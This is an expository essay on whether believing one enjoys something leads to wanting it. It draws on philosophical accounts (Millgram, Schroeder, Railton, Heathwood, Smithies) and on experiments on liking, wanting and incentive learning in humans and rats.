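# Learning that one likes something and coming to want it: how the two can come apart

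## Liking, believing that one likes, and wanting

Pleasure is the most familiar source of motivation. People eat what they enjoy and return to places where they enjoyed themselves. A belief that the thing is enjoyable and a desire for it seem to come between the pleasure and the return. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an agent that learns it enjoys something thereby comes to want it, or whether wanting requires a separate process.

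Anna tries her first olive at a party, enjoys it, and concludes that she likes olives. The following week she sees a jar in a shop and buys it. Each step could have gone differently. She might have been too absorbed in conversation to notice that she was enjoying the olive. She might have noticed, told everyone that olives were delicious, and never wanted more. Or she might have gone home with no opinion about olives and still reached for the jar a week later.

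Liking is the pleasure an agent takes in something when it gets it, whether or not the agent notices or remembers the pleasure. A belief about liking is the agent's belief, true or false, that it enjoys or would enjoy the thing. A desire, or want, is a standing state that is directed at an outcome and disposes the agent to pursue it. A standing state persists even when it is not affecting what the agent thinks or does, as when someone wants new skates for months but thinks of them only now and then.

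This definition of desire follows the action-based theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes this theory as the most widely held. On a rival pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be the case. On another rival, the good-based theory, it is to believe the thing good. If "pleasant" replaced "good" in that theory, Anna's belief would be her desire, and nobody could have one without the other. The action-based definition leaves open whether someone can, which is a good reason to start from it.

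Liking and desire also relate to time differently. We enjoy what is present, whereas desire, according to the essay *Pleasure and Desire*, aims at the future, the past or a situation that might have been. The essay also argues that enjoying something is not the same as wanting it to continue, since a person who takes pleasure in finishing an onerous task rarely wants to continue it.

### Measuring the three states

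The psychologist Kent Berridge (2003) lists three ways to measure pleasure: people's ratings, the work that people or animals will do for a reward, and the immediate reactions of face and body to the reward. The reactions are the most useful measure for animals. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) reports that sweet tastes produce lip licking and rhythmic tongue movements in newborn babies, apes, monkeys and rats, while bitter tastes produce gapes. Reactions to the same taste can change with its value to the animal, which suggests that they reflect pleasure and not just the presence of sugar. Rats normally react with dislike to a solution three times as salty as seawater, but after researchers had depleted them of sodium, they reacted to it as favourably as to sugar.

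Researchers can ask people how much they like something, preferably while they are experiencing it. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes an experiment in which participants moved a sliding knob to record their pleasure or discomfort moment by moment while watching short films, some of coral reefs and some of amputations. Kahneman and his colleagues acknowledge that such ratings correlate imperfectly with physical indicators. Berridge and colleagues add that introspection can confuse people about how much they like a reward, and that a very low dose of intravenous cocaine can produce measurable "liking" reactions with no feeling of pleasure. They use the quotation marks to distinguish the measured reaction from the conscious feeling. When a person's facial reaction and rating disagree, a researcher who trusts the face must call something pleasure that the person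 does not feel, while one who trusts the rating may be mistaking a belief about liking for the liking itself.

Effort is a poor measure of pleasure here, because using it as one assumes that effort follows enjoyment, which is the question at issue. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson (2016) recall that most investigators, themselves included, once interpreted any change in how much an animal pursued a reward as a change in how much the animal enjoyed it.

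The natural way to measure a belief is to ask for a report, such as whether Anna likes olives. The timing of the question matters. The odour study *When Flexibility Is Stable* contrasts rating a smell while smelling it with rating how pleasant it would be to visit a holiday destination. Both ratings may use the same scale, but the holiday rating is a prediction. Reports can also mislead because people may praise a host's olives out of politeness, and because they hold beliefs that do not come to mind when somebody asks. Animals cannot report their beliefs, so a researcher has to infer what a rat expects from its behaviour, and usually infers what it wants from the same behaviour.

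Choice and effort are the usual measures of desire, such as whether Anna picks the olives over the nuts, how much she will pay for them, and how far she will walk to get them. But a choice shows only which desire prevailed, not what other desires were present. Somebody can crave a mango and be unwilling to go out for one. Action can also suggest a desire that the person doesn't have. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault and, because of that belief, becomes disposed to serve that way, even though he does not want to double fault.

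### The grid of cases

Liking and desire are each either present or absent. Belief has three values, because Anna may believe that she enjoys olives, believe that she does not, or have no belief either way. This gives twelve combinations. "Liking" here means the pleasure Anna would in fact have if she ate an olive, and her belief is true if it matches the liking in the same row. The table leaves out three combinations that raise no difficulty. One is the person who dislikes olives, knows it and avoids them. The other two are people who have never thought about olives and do not want any, whether or not they would like them.

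| Liking | Belief | Desire | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | That she enjoys them (true) | Yes | She enjoys olives, knows it and buys a jar. |
| Yes | That she enjoys them (true) | No | She sincerely praises olives and never feels moved to get one. |
| Yes | None | Yes | She ate them while distracted, noticed nothing, and now reaches for the dish. |
| Yes | That she does not (false) | Yes | She says that she hates olives, means it, and keeps emptying the bowl. |
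| Yes | That she does not (false) | No | She refuses olives all her life and would have loved them. |
| No | That she enjoys them (false) | Yes | She misremembers the olives of a holiday, orders some and is disappointed. |
| No | That she enjoys them (false) | No | Her mother wrongly tells her that she loves olives; she believes it and leaves them alone. |
| No | None | Yes | She has never tasted one and wants to, out of curiosity. |
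| No | That she does not (true) | Yes | She expects no pleasure from the olives on the bar and still feels drawn to them. |

Each row describes a person's state at one moment, and people can reach the same state in different ways. The woman who praises olives but does not want any may never have wanted them, or she may have wanted them for years and then stopped, and only the first possibility is relevant to how wants begin.

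### Four kinds of utility

Economists following Jeremy Bentham once used "utility" for pleasure and pain. In modern economics it means the weight of an outcome in a decision, which the economist infers from choices. Kahneman and colleagues argue for keeping both notions. Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, took over the scheme in a four-part form, which fits the three states fairly well:

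- Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain of an outcome as the agent undergoes it, which is liking.
- Remembered utility is the agent's later evaluation of a past experience, a belief about liking in the past tense.
- Predicted utility is how much the agent expects to enjoy a future outcome, a belief about liking in the future tense.
- Decision utility is how strongly the agent is moved to choose the outcome, which is desire as it stands at the moment of choice.

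These kinds of utility do not fully match liking, believing that one likes, and wanting. Kahneman and colleagues treat remembered utility as one of two measures of experienced utility, along with the moment-by-moment record. They define predicted utility in terms of beliefs, while Berridge and Aldridge also include predictions based only on association. It is debatable whether a rat that associates a lever with sugar believes anything about what it will enjoy. Decision utility can rise sharply when a reminder of the reward appears and then fall again, which a standing desire need not do.

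In an example from Kahneman and colleagues' paper, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters. They therefore differ in experienced utility but not in decision utility. The patient is invented, however, and the example assumes that someone who does not remember the shock would be indifferent. If a man avoided the toaster that gave the shock but did not know why, he would be a case of motivation without belief. Experiments would have to establish whether such people exist.

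In the cold-water experiment from the same paper, 32 people each held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, and on another trial for 60 seconds at 14°C plus 30 more while the temperature rose to 15°C. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one, plus more. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 whose pain had clearly eased towards the end. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people remember roughly an average of the worst moment and the last, nearly ignore duration, and then choose by that memory. Decision utility therefore followed remembered utility, and both departed from what the subjects had felt. The result separates liking from believing that one likes, but it doesn't separate that belief from desire. If anything, it suggests that desire depends on the belief.

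Berridge and Aldridge use the four terms to separate two ways of wanting the wrong thing. In the more familiar one, decision utility equals predicted utility, but neither matches experienced utility. For example, Anna orders the holiday olives because she wrongly expects to enjoy them. Berridge and Aldridge call such a choice mistaken but rational. In the other, decision utility exceeds predicted utility, so the agent chooses something it does not expect to like. They call this irrational, but admit that decision utility is hard to isolate from predicted utility in practice. They pay less attention to the opposite case, in which someone expects to enjoy something but is not correspondingly motivated to choose it. This need not be irrational, because they consider only decisions based on pleasure, and Anna may have other reasons to refuse an olive.

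Berridge (2023) argues that desire is distinct from the prediction of gain, because animals can want outcomes that they remember and predict to be bad. He notes that the two usually match so closely that some theorists define desire as the prediction of gain.

### Which kind of wanting

Two further distinctions affect what counts as a desire in the grid. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake; a merely instrumental desire is for something only as a means. Imagine a tablet that gives Anna exactly the pleasure of an olive without the olive. If she wants olives only as a means to pleasure, the tablet should do just as well. (One might object that eating an olive with enjoyment is an instance of pleasure and not a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the name "realizer desire" for wanting something as an instance of what one wants intrinsically.)

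Most people want pleasure. If Anna wants pleasure and believes that olives would give her some, then insofar as she is rational she will form an instrumental desire for olives, and few philosophers find this mysterious. So a person who believes that she enjoys olives but has no desire for them at all must be unusual. Either she does not want pleasure, or she has failed to infer that eating olives is a way to get it. A person who has the belief but no *intrinsic* desire for olives may be quite ordinary, since she may still want them for the pleasure they give.

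The other distinction is between wanting and "wanting". Berridge and his colleagues use the quotation marks when they mean incentive salience, the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts. Ordinary wanting, in Berridge and Robinson's usage, is a cognitive desire with a goal that the person can state. The two normally occur together, but a recovering addict may sincerely want to abstain and still "want" the drug when its cues appear. "Wanting" moves people to act, so it is arguably a desire. But it comes in pulses and attaches to cues as well as outcomes, so evidence of "wanting" is not necessarily evidence of a standing desire for the thing itself. Pleasure does not produce the pull by itself either. In a paper on food rewards, Berridge describes "liking" alone as a triggered state with no object of desire and no motivation for more.

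### What a dissociation can show

A single dissociation is a case in which an agent has A without B. It shows that A is not enough for B, but not that two processes are involved, because one process might produce both, with B needing more of it. For example, a faint pleasure could be enough to make Anna say that she likes olives but not enough to make her buy any. A double dissociation adds a case of B without A. Suppose that a single quantity *q* produced both, with A appearing once *q* reaches *a* and B once it reaches *b*. The first case requires *a* to be lower than *b*, and the second requires *b* to be lower than *a*. No single quantity can meet both requirements if the thresholds are the same in both cases and each measure tracks its own state.

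According to Berridge and colleagues, suppressing the neurotransmitter dopamine reduces "wanting" and raising it with amphetamine increases "wanting", in both cases without changing "liking". Both results show that "wanting" can change without "liking", though it is easy to miscount them as showing separation in both directions. Evidence for the converse came from another experiment. Opioid stimulation at a small site in the nucleus accumbens, deep in the forebrain, increases both, but when researchers blocked opioid receptors at a connected site, the extra "liking" disappeared and the extra "wanting" remained. Together these findings make a good case that "liking" and "wanting" are separable. They do not settle whether belief and desire are, because the tongue movements used to assess "liking" in rats are evidence of what a rat enjoys, not of what it believes about its enjoyment.

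A difference in scores is even weaker evidence that liking and wanting are separate. Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist who thinks that they are normally two aspects of one reward system, gives an example in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. Someone has a 0.5 probability of getting fruit juice worth 1. The juice has a motivational value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 before the outcome and a value of 1 once it arrives, but both numbers come from the same reward value. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) proposes another way liking and wanting could differ, in which "liking" is a quick first estimate of a thing's long-run worth that later information can cancel. An agent could then "like" something and reasonably make no effort to get it.

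### The two questions

Suppose an agent starts with no belief about whether it enjoys some outcome and no desire for that outcome. Can it learn that it enjoys the outcome without coming to desire it? Can it come to desire the outcome without ever having believed that it enjoys it?

To show that someone can believe they like something without wanting it, a case must be one in which the desire is absent, not just outweighed by a diet, suspended by a full stomach, or not acted on because the shops are shut. It must also be clear whether the person lacks only an intrinsic desire or any desire for the thing. To show that someone can want something without believing they like it, the belief must be absent, not just unreported, and must have been absent while the desire formed. This excludes someone who came to want the thing through the belief and later forgot the belief. The desire must also be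 for the outcome, not just a pull towards a cue or a habit.

Whether people can believe they like something without wanting it is a separate question from whether they can want it without believing they like it. If belief can occur without desire but desire never forms without belief, then belief may be necessary for desire, but something else is also needed. If desire can form without belief but belief always leads to desire, then belief is sufficient for desire but not necessary. For neither state to require or guarantee the other, each must be able to occur without the other.

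## Philosophical accounts of the step from belief to desire

Michelle worked for a company that supplied indoor plants to offices. One of her trees had lost almost all its leaves, and instead of paying for a replacement she tried to save it. She pruned it, cleared off the dead material, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone. The tree recovered, and Michelle was thrilled. She concluded that she liked bringing living things back to health through her own skill and perseverance, and decided that her next job would involve looking after living things.

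This story comes from Elijah Millgram's *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993), and he borrowed it from an acquaintance. Michelle did not want any of these things at first. She worked on the tree because she thought her job included keeping expensive replacements to a minimum. By the end she had enjoyed something, believed that she enjoyed it, and wanted more of it. Several theories of pleasure and desire imply that the belief did not produce the want, or could not have done so alone.

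### Trees as a means to pleasure

Perhaps Michelle wanted pleasure all along, and reasoned like this:

1. I want pleasure.
2. Tending trees gives me pleasure.
3. So I want to tend trees.

Only the second step came from her experience with the tree. On this instrumental account, Michelle learned a fact about herself and applied it to a goal she already had. The account fits a common picture of rational choice, which Peter Railton describes in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017). In this picture, evidence changes people's beliefs, but their basic preferences are given, and on some versions they stay much the same throughout life.

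If the instrumental account is right, a belief about liking produces only instrumental desires, never intrinsic ones. The belief is also necessary, because it is one of the premises from which the desire is derived. If Michelle had formed no view of what tending trees would bring her, she would have had nothing from which to derive a desire to tend them.

Anna's pleasure tablet suggests testing the account by offering Michelle some other work, such as restoring old furniture, that she believes would thrill her as much. A lasting preference for trees would count against the account but not refute it, because a defender could credit her with some further background desire, perhaps for greenery. Millgram complains about this kind of move. Someone wants a blender but, after thinking it over, decides on a food processor, so the instrumentalist says that she really wanted a glitzy kitchen appliance.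 Then she decides on expensive spices instead, and the instrumentalist has to say that she wanted excitement in the kitchen. Millgram expects defenders who retreat like this to end up appealing to a desire for pleasure or happiness, since it is hard to deny that anyone wants those.

### Pleasure as a sign of what is worth wanting

Millgram first replies that Michelle says she wants to tend trees, not that she wants to get pleasure by tending them. He grants that the difference is subtle. Her description is also weak evidence, since people are often wrong about why they want things. His main reply rests on a theory of what pleasure is.

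When someone who believes that there is milk in the refrigerator opens the door and sees it, she forms a new belief without inferring it from others, and if challenged she will notice a feeling of conviction. Millgram thinks that pleasure plays the same part in reasoning about what to do. When Michelle enjoys reviving the tree, her enjoyment *is* a judgment, made without inference, that what she is doing is desirable. The judgment is defeasible, meaning that she may later have reason to withdraw it, as people sometimes have reason to distrust their eyes. She may also make it without noticing. Millgram calls pleasure a feeling rather than a sensation, and he thinks people can have feelings without realising it, as a depressed man may not know that he is depressed.

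Michelle might then conclude from her work that reviving trees gives her pleasure, or that reviving trees is desirable. The two conclusions look similar, but Millgram calls the first theoretical. It is a fact about her psychology, comparable to learning that she can't help believing well-groomed young men with attaché cases, and it does not support action in the way the second does. By drawing the second conclusion, she acquires a new end.

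He defends this by comparing seeking pleasure to seeking conviction. People who inquire into something want the truth, though they usually finish with more convictions than they started with. Someone who wanted conviction for its own sake could spend her time with persuasive salesmen, but once she understood what she was doing, she would find it hard to be convinced. Millgram thinks the same happens to someone who seeks pleasure without caring whether it indicates anything desirable. Her pleasures come to seem hollow and soon stop being pleasures. Michelle's reasoning doesn't have this weakness, because she can know exactly how she came to care about trees and still care about them.

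The comparison shows that although people tend to move towards what pleases them, it does not follow that pleasure is their goal, any more than it follows that conviction is the goal of science. But I doubt that it refutes the instrumental account, because a pleasure that indicates nothing further still seems worth having, whereas a false conviction is no use to an inquirer. Anna does not enjoy her olives any less when she reflects that the taste is merely nice. Whether pleasures fade under this sort of reflection is a question for psychology, and Millgram offers no experiment. He considers a man who wants chocolate cake because it will be pleasant. Millgram has to say that the man wants certain sensations, which he will find desirable when he gets them, and he admits that his account is somewhat forced here.

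Millgram's account also leaves a gap between judgment and desire. Even if Michelle's enjoyment is a judgment that reviving trees is desirable, she may not want to revive them. Millgram holds that people desire only what they think desirable, which makes the judgment necessary for desire but not sufficient. He writes that her pleasure helped her decide that tending trees ought to be one of her ends, but a person can decide this and still not be drawn to the activity. The desire-as-belief thesis would close the gap by making the judgment and the desire the same state, but it has formal problems.

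On Millgram's theory, a person can believe that she enjoys something and not want it. Michelle might have learned from a colleague that she always smiles when she is pruning, and treated this as a mere curiosity. Secondhand information can still affect what someone wants, however, since Millgram allows that a friend's word that a show is vastly entertaining can take the place of seeing it. The reverse is also possible on his theory. If pleasure can go unnoticed, it could presumably change what she wants before she has any opinion about what she enjoys.

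A second case of his suggests the same thing, though it concerns an aversion. Pat, who waited tables in New York while trying to become a dancer, stayed in each job for less time than in the one before. She cried constantly and took a long time to understand what was making her miserable. Finally she quit on the first day of a new job, before taking an order. Her willingness to wait tables seems to have declined before she knew that it was making her miserable. But Pat had found things to hate in each job, so she did have some beliefs about what she disliked, and the story is one person's recollection.

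It would count against Millgram's account if someone enjoyed an activity, had no reason to distrust the enjoyment, and still never came to see the activity as worth doing. She would be like someone who stares at the milk and forms no belief about it. It would be equally a problem for his account if someone wanted something while seeing nothing desirable in it.

### Wants that depend on the reward system

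Suppose Michelle does judge that her enjoyment is a good reason to tend trees. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judgments about reasons are the only springs of intentional action, so her judgment needs no help from a separate desire. Timothy Schroeder, in another chapter of *The Nature of Desire*, calls views of this family "cognitivism" and argues that neuroscience counts against them. He reconstructs how the brain produces a voluntary movement:

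1. Perceptions and thoughts in the cortex prime many possible movements at once. Seeing a friend may prime both a hug and a handshake.
2. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suppress all of these movements by default.
3. The same perceptions and thoughts reach the reward system, which responds to some and ignores others. Its dopamine signal rises when the reward is greater than expected and dips when it is smaller.
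4. The dopamine signal combines with the perceptions and thoughts in the basal ganglia, which then release one of the primed movements.

On this picture, thought needs the reward system to produce action. A cognitivist might reply that judgments about reasons can bypass that system, and Schroeder finds two ways they could. A thought might overpower the suppression directly, but the best model for that is the tics of Tourette syndrome, which people experience as alien to them. Or it might work through connections already built up in the basal ganglia, but those are habits. Neither tics nor habits look much like deliberate decisions, such as deciding to change jobs.

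The cognitivist could say instead that activity in the reward system just is the judgment about reasons. Schroeder objects by appealing to Parkinson's disease, which kills the cells that supply dopamine to the basal ganglia. As the disease gets worse, patients find it harder to start an action or to switch from one to another, but they do not change what they say they have reason to do. If this activity were the judgment, a patient paralysed by the disease would have lost the ability to judge what she has most reason to do, which is hard to believe.

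This is a good argument that judging is not the same as producing a dopamine signal, but it is not evidence that patients judge without wanting. A woman who cannot get out of her chair presumably still wants to get up, and Schroeder does not identify her desire with the dopamine signal either. A cognitivist could therefore say that the disease cuts judgments off from movement, just as Schroeder can say of desires. His argument from perception is harder to answer. The taste of a mango or the colours of an abstract painting can activate the reward system as effectively as any thought about reasons. So a person may reach for the mango without judging anything about reasons, and the cognitivist must deny either that the taste moved her or that she acted.

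Schroeder himself proposes that an intrinsic desire is a perception or thought of something, connected to the reward system in a way that makes the thing count as a reward. This connection disposes the person to pursue the thing and to feel pleasure when she seems to be getting it.

Applied to Michelle, this account puts the desire before the pleasure. Pleasure is normally an effect of activity in the reward system, and apparent progress towards something a person already wants for its own sake can set off that activity. Her thrill therefore suggests that she already had an intrinsic desire, perhaps to overcome difficulties or to see things flourish, and that saving the tree satisfied it. She would have discovered a desire rather than acquired one. Alternatively, reviving trees may have become a reward for her as she worked. Schroeder allows for this, since he describes the brain's dispositions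 to treat some things as rewards as fairly stable but not immutable. However, his chapter does not explain how these dispositions change, which is the step at issue here.

On this theory, belief and desire can easily separate. Michelle could believe that she enjoys reviving trees without the thought of reviving them being suitably connected to her reward system, or have the connection without the belief. Schroeder cites an experiment in which people learned by trial and error which arbitrary images predicted "rain" and which "shine". Amnesic patients improved almost as fast as healthy people, though they could not consciously recall the training. Patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the training normally but performed close to chance. However, this result shows a separation between remembering and acquiring a habit, rather than between belief and desire, because the participants did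 not come to want what they learned to predict.

An intrinsic desire for something that the person's reward system never treated as a reward would count against Schroeder's account. It would count just as much against the account if believing that one likes something reliably produced a new intrinsic desire, whatever the state of the reward system.

### Desires that learn from experience

Railton's example is a law graduate who gets her dream job at a leading New York firm, becomes a partner ahead of schedule, and finds that this isn't the life she wants. Railton thinks that her desire, as well as her beliefs, changed through learning. A defender of the instrumental account will say that she learned only a fact: she wanted a satisfying life and had mistakenly believed that partnership would provide one.

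He gives belief and desire the same structure. To believe something is to have a degree of confidence that it is so. This confidence produces an expectation, and it strengthens or weakens as experience meets or violates that expectation. In a desire, a favourable feeling towards some state of affairs takes the place of confidence. The feeling produces an expectation that the state of affairs will be satisfying or beneficial, and a corresponding motivation to bring it about. The feeling tends to grow if the outcome is better than expected and to fade, along with the motivation, if the outcome disappoints.

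To use invented numbers, Michelle might expect reviving a tree to be worth 2 out of 10 and find it worth 8. The surplus of 6 would strengthen her favourable feeling towards reviving trees. If she expects 5 the next time and again gets 8, the feeling would grow by less. When she expects 8 and gets 8, it would stop growing. She would not need the thought "I enjoy this" at any stage. She may well have it, but as a second effect of the same experience, not as the cause of her desire.

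This kind of learning would be impossible for a want that included no favourable view for experience to correct. Hunger would be such a want if it were only a drive to make up a shortage of food. Railton responds with a finding that dogs still strongly wanted to eat when food appeared, even when experimenters kept their stomachs full through a feeding tube. He takes this to show that the dogs valued eating itself.

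Railton also draws on David Hume, who observed that people often choose a small advantage now over a larger one later, even when they are fully convinced that the later one is better. If Hume is right, the strength of a desire does not depend only on beliefs about value. This does not show that desires learn, and neither does the lawyer's case, because her beliefs about life as a partner changed along with her desire, and either change could have produced the other. A stronger case would be a lawyer who kept believing that partnership was satisfying and found an excuse for every miserable week, yet wanted it less each year.

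Railton makes the expectation of satisfaction part of desire, so whether he allows desire without belief depends on what an expectation is. If every such expectation is a belief about liking (or about some other benefit), nobody can desire a thing without such a belief, although the favourable feeling produces the belief rather than the reverse. But Railton says that desire can operate without any judgment, and Schroeder distinguishes conscious expectations from "gut-level" ones, which the brain appears to compute in a different region. If Michelle's expectation is gut-level, she could want to revive trees and have no idea whether she would enjoy it.

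Railton allows belief without desire, and he accepts that the two parts of a desire, favourable feeling and motivation, can separate. In weakness of will, a person feels strongly favourable towards a goal but is not correspondingly motivated to pursue it. In addiction, craving continues after the drug has stopped giving any euphoria. This looks like a counterexample because, on his theory, repeated disappointment should have weakened the craving. Railton treats addiction as a malfunction in which the favourable feeling no longer controls motivation. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Stronger evidence against it would be healthy people whose desire for something stayed just as strong despite repeated disappointment, with no apparent interference.

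### Enjoying as a kind of wanting

So far, this report has treated Michelle's enjoyment and her desire as separate. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2006) argues that a pleasant sensation is simply one that the person having it wants to be having. If so, liking a sensation might seem to include wanting it, with no belief needed to connect the two.

Heathwood reaches his definition by correcting simpler ones. A man who cleans a wound with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting because it is a sign that the alcohol is working, but the sting is not pleasant. So the desire must be for the sensation for its own sake. A man who loved the cereal Froot Loops as a child may want that taste again for its own sake, get it, and find it far too sweet. So the desire must be for the particular sensation he is having, and he must have the desire while he is having the sensation.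 The final definition is roughly that a sensation is a sensory pleasure at time *t* if and only if the person having it desires of that very sensation, at *t* and for its own sake, that it be occurring at *t*.

By "desire" Heathwood means any favourable attitude, including one towards something a person already has. This is much weaker than a standing disposition to pursue something. He also accepts an example from the philosopher David Perry, in which someone passes a garden and enjoys the scent of the flowers but has no inclination to sniff, linger or come back. On Heathwood's theory, the passer-by wanted the scent while smelling it but formed no lasting desire for it. The man with the cereal is the opposite case, because he had a lasting desire for a taste he no longer liked.

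Michelle's new desire therefore remains unexplained. Heathwood's definition covers only sensations, and much of what she enjoyed was doing a difficult job well, though he hopes to extend the approach to enjoyment generally. Even if he succeeds, wanting this experience while it lasts is different from wanting, a month later, to tend other trees, and only the later desire has to incline her to do anything about her career.

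Believing that one would enjoy something doesn't by itself produce a desire for it either. When someone says "I want that beer because it's pleasant", Heathwood takes him to mean roughly that he wants the beer because, when he tastes it, he will want the taste he is getting. On this view, to believe that one would enjoy something is to predict a desire. But people can predict a desire without already having it. A man who has given up smoking may know that he would want the sensation if he had a cigarette in his mouth, and be glad that he doesn't want a cigarette now. Heathwood says only that people who know that something would bring them pleasure *often* form a desire for it, and he thinks stronger claims of this kind are most naturally read as matters for empirical psychology.

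Heathwood's theory rules out enjoying a sensation without wanting it at the time. It also rules out having a sensation and wanting it for its own sake without enjoying it. The philosopher Fred Feldman proposed a counterexample to the second claim, in which a scientist makes himself dizzy for his research and gradually comes to want the dizziness for its own sake, but still does not find it pleasant. Heathwood replies that anyone attracted to the sensation itself must like it, and that someone who likes it finds it pleasant, however odd his tastes. It is hard to see what experimental result could refute this reply.

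In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies offers a more ordinary case against Heathwood's wider view, on which being pleased about something is wanting it while believing that one has it. Barbara is depressed without knowing it. She asks a bartender to leave a game on the television, and he does. She knows she has what she wanted, but she feels no pleasure. But Smithies describes Barbara as wanting to keep watching in the hope that she will begin to enjoy the game. By Heathwood's test, someone who wants a thing for a further reason does not want it for its own sake, so the example works only if Barbara simply wants to watch.

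Smithies proposes that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one imagines it, or displeasure when one imagines its absence. On this account, Michelle wants to tend trees if she is disposed to feel pleasure when she imagines tending them. Smithies holds that desires typically motivate people but need not, so she could want this without being disposed to act on it. A woman who loved to imagine reviving trees but never felt motivated to do it would still count as wanting to revive them. On the action-based definition, she would only know, or think she knew, that she would enjoy it.

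## How tasting changes what an animal works for

On Railton's theory, getting what one wants can strengthen or weaken the want. Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and other psychologists have studied a similar process in rats, mostly by changing what a food is worth to a rat and then checking whether the rat still works for it. A 1993 chapter by Dickinson and Balleine, quoted in the lecture notes *Preference vs Aversion*, describes a relevant experience that Dickinson had himself.

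On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon for the first time and found it refreshing. Afterwards he drank too much red wine and was sick. The next day he woke thirsty and walked back to the melon stall. His appetite faded when he saw the slices, and when he managed to take a bite he discovered that he now had an aversion to the fruit. He had not eaten it since.

Dickinson and Balleine propose that his desire for watermelon changed in two steps. The sickness created a link between melon and nausea, but the link was latent and did not yet change his desire, so he still set out for the stall. Although the melon he tasted there was perfectly good, the link produced disgust, and the disgust changed his desire. They call the second step incentive learning, which means learning the value of an outcome by consuming it in a given bodily state. This learning then changes the actions aimed at that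 outcome.

The story is only an anecdote, and it does not separate belief from desire. On his way to the stall, Dickinson wanted melon and presumably expected to enjoy it. He lost both the desire and the expectation within a few minutes.

### Sickness and sugar

The experiments use an outcome revaluation test. A rat learns to press a lever for a food, the experimenter changes the food's value while the lever is absent, and the rat then gets the lever back. In this last session, called an extinction test, pressing delivers nothing. If the lever still delivered the food, the rat could learn by trial and error that pressing now had a nasty result. Without the food, it has to rely on what it already knows about the lever and the food.

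Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe how this research developed in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made them ill by injecting lithium chloride after they ate the pellets. After several rounds of this, the rats ate fewer pellets and also pressed less in the extinction test. Because the rats had tasted the pellets again after first falling ill, the result fits two explanations. Learning that sucrose signals illness may have been enough to make them press less, or they may have had to taste the sucrose again and find it disgusting.

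Balleine and Dickinson separated the two explanations in 1991 by making rats ill only once. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose solution in one session. Some were given an injection to make them ill immediately afterwards, while others were given it too late to associate the illness with the sucrose. According to the lecture *Two Kinds of Motivational State*, half of each group then drank sucrose again before the test, and the other half drank water. If sucrose had become a signal of illness, every rat injected immediately should have pressed less. Only those that had drunk the sucrose again did so, while those given water kept pressing for it even though it would have disgusted them.

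In a later experiment of the same kind, Balleine and colleagues checked whether the second taste had simply strengthened the aversion or reminded the rats of being ill. After the extinction test, they let the rats earn sucrose again, and the rats that had had the second taste gave it up no faster than the others. The aversion was equally strong in both groups, but only one group had acted on it before this session.

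### Hunger and thirst

Illness is unusual, so it matters whether ordinary needs work the same way. In the 1940s, two leading theorists of learning, Clark Hull and Edward Tolman, disagreed about this. Hull held that the level of need directly affects how hard an animal works. Tolman thought an animal has to learn what a food is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state.

In 1992, Balleine tested whether rats must eat a food when full before fullness makes them work less for it. He trained hungry rats to press for food pellets. Half of them had eaten the pellets earlier when they were not hungry. He then let some of the rats eat as much as they liked before an extinction test, in which pressing produced no pellets. Fullness reduced pressing only in the rats that had earlier eaten the pellets when not hungry. The other full rats pressed as much as rats that were still hungry. Dickinson,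 Balleine and colleagues replicated the result in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Similarly, rats that learned to press when full do not press more when hungry until they have eaten the food while hungry.

Dickinson and Dawson had earlier trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned food pellets and the other earned sucrose solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, which made the solution more useful to them than the dry pellets. Rats that had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty favoured the action that had earned the solution. The others showed no preference, although they had drunk the solution many times and could have noticed that it was wet.

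Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) studied a change in thirst alone in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*. Rats drank a flavoured sugar or starch solution, some while thirsty and some while they had all the water they wanted. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. Finally, the experimenters tested half of each group thirsty and half not thirsty, without delivering any solution. The table gives the average number of presses in the test as a percentage of those in the last training session.

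| State when first drinking the solution | State in the test | Presses in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sated | Sated | 40% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

As Tolman would have predicted, sated rats pressed less only if they had already tasted the solution while sated. The difference between this group and the other three combined was statistically reliable. But each group had only eight rats, and the results do not fit the theory neatly. The rats that were thirsty throughout did not press much more than the group at 40 per cent, and much of the overall difference comes from the unusually high figure of 107.

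The second experiment by Lopez and colleagues is more convincing, because each of its 36 rats served as its own comparison. Each rat drank one solution while thirsty and another while sated. Then, while thirsty, it learned to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for the other. In the test, the rats were sated and could perform either action. They did less of the one that had earned the solution they had drunk while sated. General sluggishness or a change in how the rats felt about the test chamber would have reduced both actions equally.

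In these thirst experiments, the rats first tasted the solution before they had ever seen a lever, so the taste could not have discouraged pressing directly. The rats must have stored something about the solution that affected an action they learned later. Many thirsty sessions at the lever did not erase it, so the rats must have kept it separate from what they learned about the same solution while thirsty.

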